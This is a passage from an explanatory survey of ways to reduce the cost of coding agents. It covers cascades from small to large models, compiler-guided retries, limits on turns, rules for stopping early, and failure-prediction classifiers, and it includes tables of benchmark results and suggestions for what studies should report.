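This is less than c_l when p is greater than c_s / c_l, so a small model at a fifth of the large model's price must solve more than 20% of the tasks to save money.

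Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, tested handing tasks from a small model to a larger one on 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) tried each task first. If it failed or ran out of time, GLM-4.7 (355 billion) started again from the original code. This used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours than the large model alone without lowering the success rate. Choosing the model for each task by human difficulty ratings would have saved 17.9% of GPU-hours.

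The saving reached 33% on easy tasks. On hard tasks, the small model's work is often wasted, and the user then waits for two runs instead of one. Zhou and colleagues calculated these results from separate recorded runs of the two models and assumed that each task had the hardware to itself, so the saving on a shared server may differ. A working system also needs a way to detect wrong patches that the small model submits on time.

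The cheapest model to start with may be neither the smallest nor the highest-scoring. Zhou and colleagues rejected a more accurate small Qwen model because it took many more turns. Better feedback can also make it unnecessary to hand the task to a more expensive model. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents repaired violations of coding rules. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was given findings from an external checker, its cost rose from $0.06 to $0.17 per change, and it produced repairs that compiled in 90% of runs. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $0.91 per change without those findings.

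A strong model can also pass parts of its work to a small one, as in *Delegent* (2026). This cut the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol to 34% of its usual level, because Sol normally spends many turns editing, testing and fixing. The cost of Claude Opus 5.5 fell to 69% of its usual level. Opus had less work to pass on because it plans more before it edits and takes only 18 turns on its own, compared with 84 for Sol.

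### Routing by error type

Arimbur suggests repairing name errors, which are usually easy to fix, and considering new samples for assertion errors. The experiment did not test this policy. It measured how often each kind of error was repaired, but not how often a new sample would have solved the same task.

Compiler errors are a better-tested case. Du, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Trellis*, found that agents often spend thousands of tokens on fixes that change no more than five lines. Their system, Trellis, repairs such errors while the model is still writing:

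1. The software sends the code to a modified compiler as the model writes it.
2. When the compiler finds an error, the software goes back to an earlier point, such as the end of a statement, and has the model continue from there. It adds a comment about the error and blocks the token at which the failed version went wrong.
3. Before each retry, the software estimates the chance of success and the cost in tokens. If more retries would probably cost more than an ordinary repair by the agent, it returns control to the agent with the error message.

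The third step applies the stopping rule directly, with the agent's own repair as the alternative. The table shows results for three models, with and without Trellis, on 318 tasks in C, C++ and TypeScript. Each model attempted every task five times.

| Model | Files that compile (%) | Tests passed (%) | Tasks resolved (%) | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 84.4 → 94.9 | 61.2 → 68.0 | 11.2 → 12.6 | 13,200 → 14,000 |
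| Nemotron 3 120B | 88.4 → 93.9 | 65.8 → 68.9 | 21.6 → 21.6 | 16,600 → 16,900 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.3 → 98.9 | 73.4 → 75.4 | 31.3 → 32.6 | 9,100 → 9,200 |

More code compiled and more tests passed, but none of the gains in resolved tasks was statistically significant. Code that compiles can still do the wrong thing. The benefit shrinks as models make fewer compiler errors. In a separate test with the smallest model, the retries raised the share of files that compiled by 7.9 percentage points over error messages alone, but increased the average time per task from 151 to 199 seconds.

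### Limits on agent turns

An agent doesn't work in fixed rounds, but software can limit its turns. Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, let three models work without a limit on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They then set limits based on how many turns each model had used, and told the agent after every turn how many it had left. With the limit at the 75th percentile, the number of turns that had been enough for three-quarters of the tasks, costs fell by 24 to 68%.

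| Model | No limit | 75th percentile | 50th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75 solved, $585 | 71 solved, $447 | 63 solved, $384 | 60 solved, $313 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 solved, $408 | 65 solved, $129 | 52 solved, $82 | 26 solved, $51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 solved, $322 | 57 solved, $198 | 57 solved, $163 | 49 solved, $120 |

Whether the 75th percentile is the best limit depends on how much a solution is worth. Without a limit, Sonnet solved four more tasks for an extra $138, or about $35 each, and GPT-4.1 solved five more at about $25 each. Those prices are several times the models' average cost per solution but less than the cost of an hour of a programmer's time. Gemini cost $278 more without a limit and solved two fewer tasks.

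A tight limit can reduce the number of tasks solved without much change in the cost per solution. Gemini cost about $2 per solved task whether the limit was set at the 25th or the 75th percentile, but at the 25th it solved 26 tasks instead of 65 and produced no patch for 63.

The reminders probably help agents finish in time. Cutting off the unlimited Sonnet runs at the 75th percentile would have left 63 successes, compared with 71 in the runs with reminders. Starting with a limit at the 50th percentile and extending it to the 75th only when necessary cut costs by a further 12 to 24%, and the change in tasks solved ranged from one fewer to two more.

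Gao and Peng calculated costs with all input at full price. Prompt caching makes late turns cost less, so with it the savings in money would probably be smaller. The differences of a few tasks may also be due to chance.

Tight limits did worse in another study. In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) set the initial limit for two agents at the 25th percentile and extended it to the 50th if necessary. Costs fell by 41%, but the share of tasks resolved fell by 10.7 percentage points. A limit can also stop runs that would succeed with more turns. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a 60-turn limit stopped 112 runs of Kimi K3, and 108 of them completed successfully when the limit was 120. Tasks with brief descriptions hit the 60-turn limit most often.

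The number of turns is an obvious place to look for savings. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) found that it explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost across 600 recorded runs, while the average length of tool output explained 4%. This does not show that agents could solve the same tasks in fewer turns.

### Stopping when the work is done

Software can stop each run once its useful work is finished, instead of giving every task the same limit. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' recorded runs and checked each intermediate patch with hidden tests. Qwen3.6-27B, running in a minimal agent, ran 18 more commands on average after the tests first passed. Those commands accounted for 42% of the cost of these runs, but in at least 80% of the runs the model submitted the patch it already had.

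Stopping once the same patch had passed the tests twice cut the cost by 23% and lowered the share of tasks resolved by 1.0 percentage point, though the experiment could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. The loss was 2.8 points in SWE-agent, which more often changes its patch after the tests pass. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the rule raised the share resolved by 0.9 points, because that model's later changes broke more patches than they repaired.

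When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen after its first passing test whether to submit, it agreed in only 6 to 7% of cases. Training it on its own runs, cut off where the rule would have stopped them, worked better, saving 30% with a loss of 1.2 points.

Guo and colleagues instead gave agents summaries of similar tasks they had solved before. The agent then rated its confidence after each edit or test run and stopped when the rating was high enough. When an agent produced several patches, a low rating could also end the search. Across six combinations of agent and model, costs fell by 32% on average, and the success rate fell by at most 0.2 points. In one of these combinations, stopping without the summaries cut costs by 59% but lowered the success rate by 10.4 points.

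### AgentStop and runs that are likely to fail

AgentStop ends runs that will probably fail. Pham and colleagues designed it for agents on personal computers, where a failed coding run used about 3 Wh, or 3% of a large laptop battery. It relies on three kinds of information that are available after every step:

- **Token probabilities:** the ten lowest probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Very low values suggest that the model was unsure.
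- **Length:** the number of tokens written, since a long step may mean that the model is struggling.
- **Repetition:** how much of the previous step's text appears again, which can reveal that the agent is going round in circles.

A small classifier built from decision trees uses this information to estimate the run's chance of success. Pham and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each step at which the check might take place, using recorded runs with known outcomes. The software checks a run once, for example after step 5, and ends it if failure looks likely enough. The check uses less than 0.04 J.

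On difficult coding and web-search tasks, AgentStop cut wasted energy by 15 to 20% while losing less than 5% of the successes. For coding, the reduction was 18 to 19% with a check after step 5. Wasted energy includes the energy used by runs that would have succeeded if AgentStop had not ended them.

The classifier is not very accurate. Given one successful and one failed run, it ranks them correctly about 60 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It still saves energy because 81% of the coding runs fail.

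Whether this is a good trade again depends on the value of a solution. The 406 failed coding runs used about 1,220 Wh, so an 18% cut saves about 220 Wh and loses up to five of the 94 solutions, or roughly 45 Wh saved per lost solution. That is three times the average of 14.4 Wh per solved task. Someone with a long list of tasks and a limited battery would solve more of them with AgentStop, but someone who needs one particular bug fixed might prefer to let the run finish. The 220 Wh estimate is somewhat high because Pham and colleagues left out energy used after step 60 when calculating the 18%. No run succeeded after that step, so a simple cap there would have lost no solutions.

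If AgentStop stops too many runs that would have succeeded, it wastes the energy already spent on them. Its accuracy also depends on the model. On web questions, it predicted the failures of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model no better than chance. Pham and colleagues have not shown that a classifier trained on one agent works on another.

*StopLoss* (2026) uses a 7-billion-parameter model to monitor a commercial one. The monitor stopped 35 of 69 failing runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, while general-purpose models used as monitors stopped at most 20. Monitoring all 213 runs cost $0.15, compared with $2.03 to $15.36 for the general-purpose models.

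### What studies should report

Kiecker and colleagues call on researchers to report and justify their repair budgets. Comparing budgets requires at least the following:

- **The cap and what counts towards it.** "Five attempts" and "five repair rounds" differ by one call. For agents, the report should also give limits on turns, tokens and time, and the number of runs that hit them.
- **The stopping rule.** Readers need to know whether the loop stopped at the first pass, and whether it used the same tests that graded the result.
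- **Results by round.** The number of tasks solved in each round, and the number never solved, are enough to calculate expected calls and break-even values.
- **Tokens.** New input, cached input, output and reasoning need separate totals that include failed tasks. Prices change, but readers can reprice token counts.
- **Energy.** The figure should cover all runs and say whether it includes idle power, the main processor and the tests.
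- **Variation.** Repeated runs show whether a late gain of one or two tasks is more than chance.

For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, such a report could look like this, using Arimbur's results:

```text
Tasks:            HumanEval, 164 problems
Cap:              4 repair rounds after the first attempt
Stopping rule:    first pass on the grading tests
Solved by round:  110, 10, 4, 1, 1 (38 never solved)
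Tokens:           195,000 in total, input and output not separated
Reasoning:        none
Energy:           not measured
```
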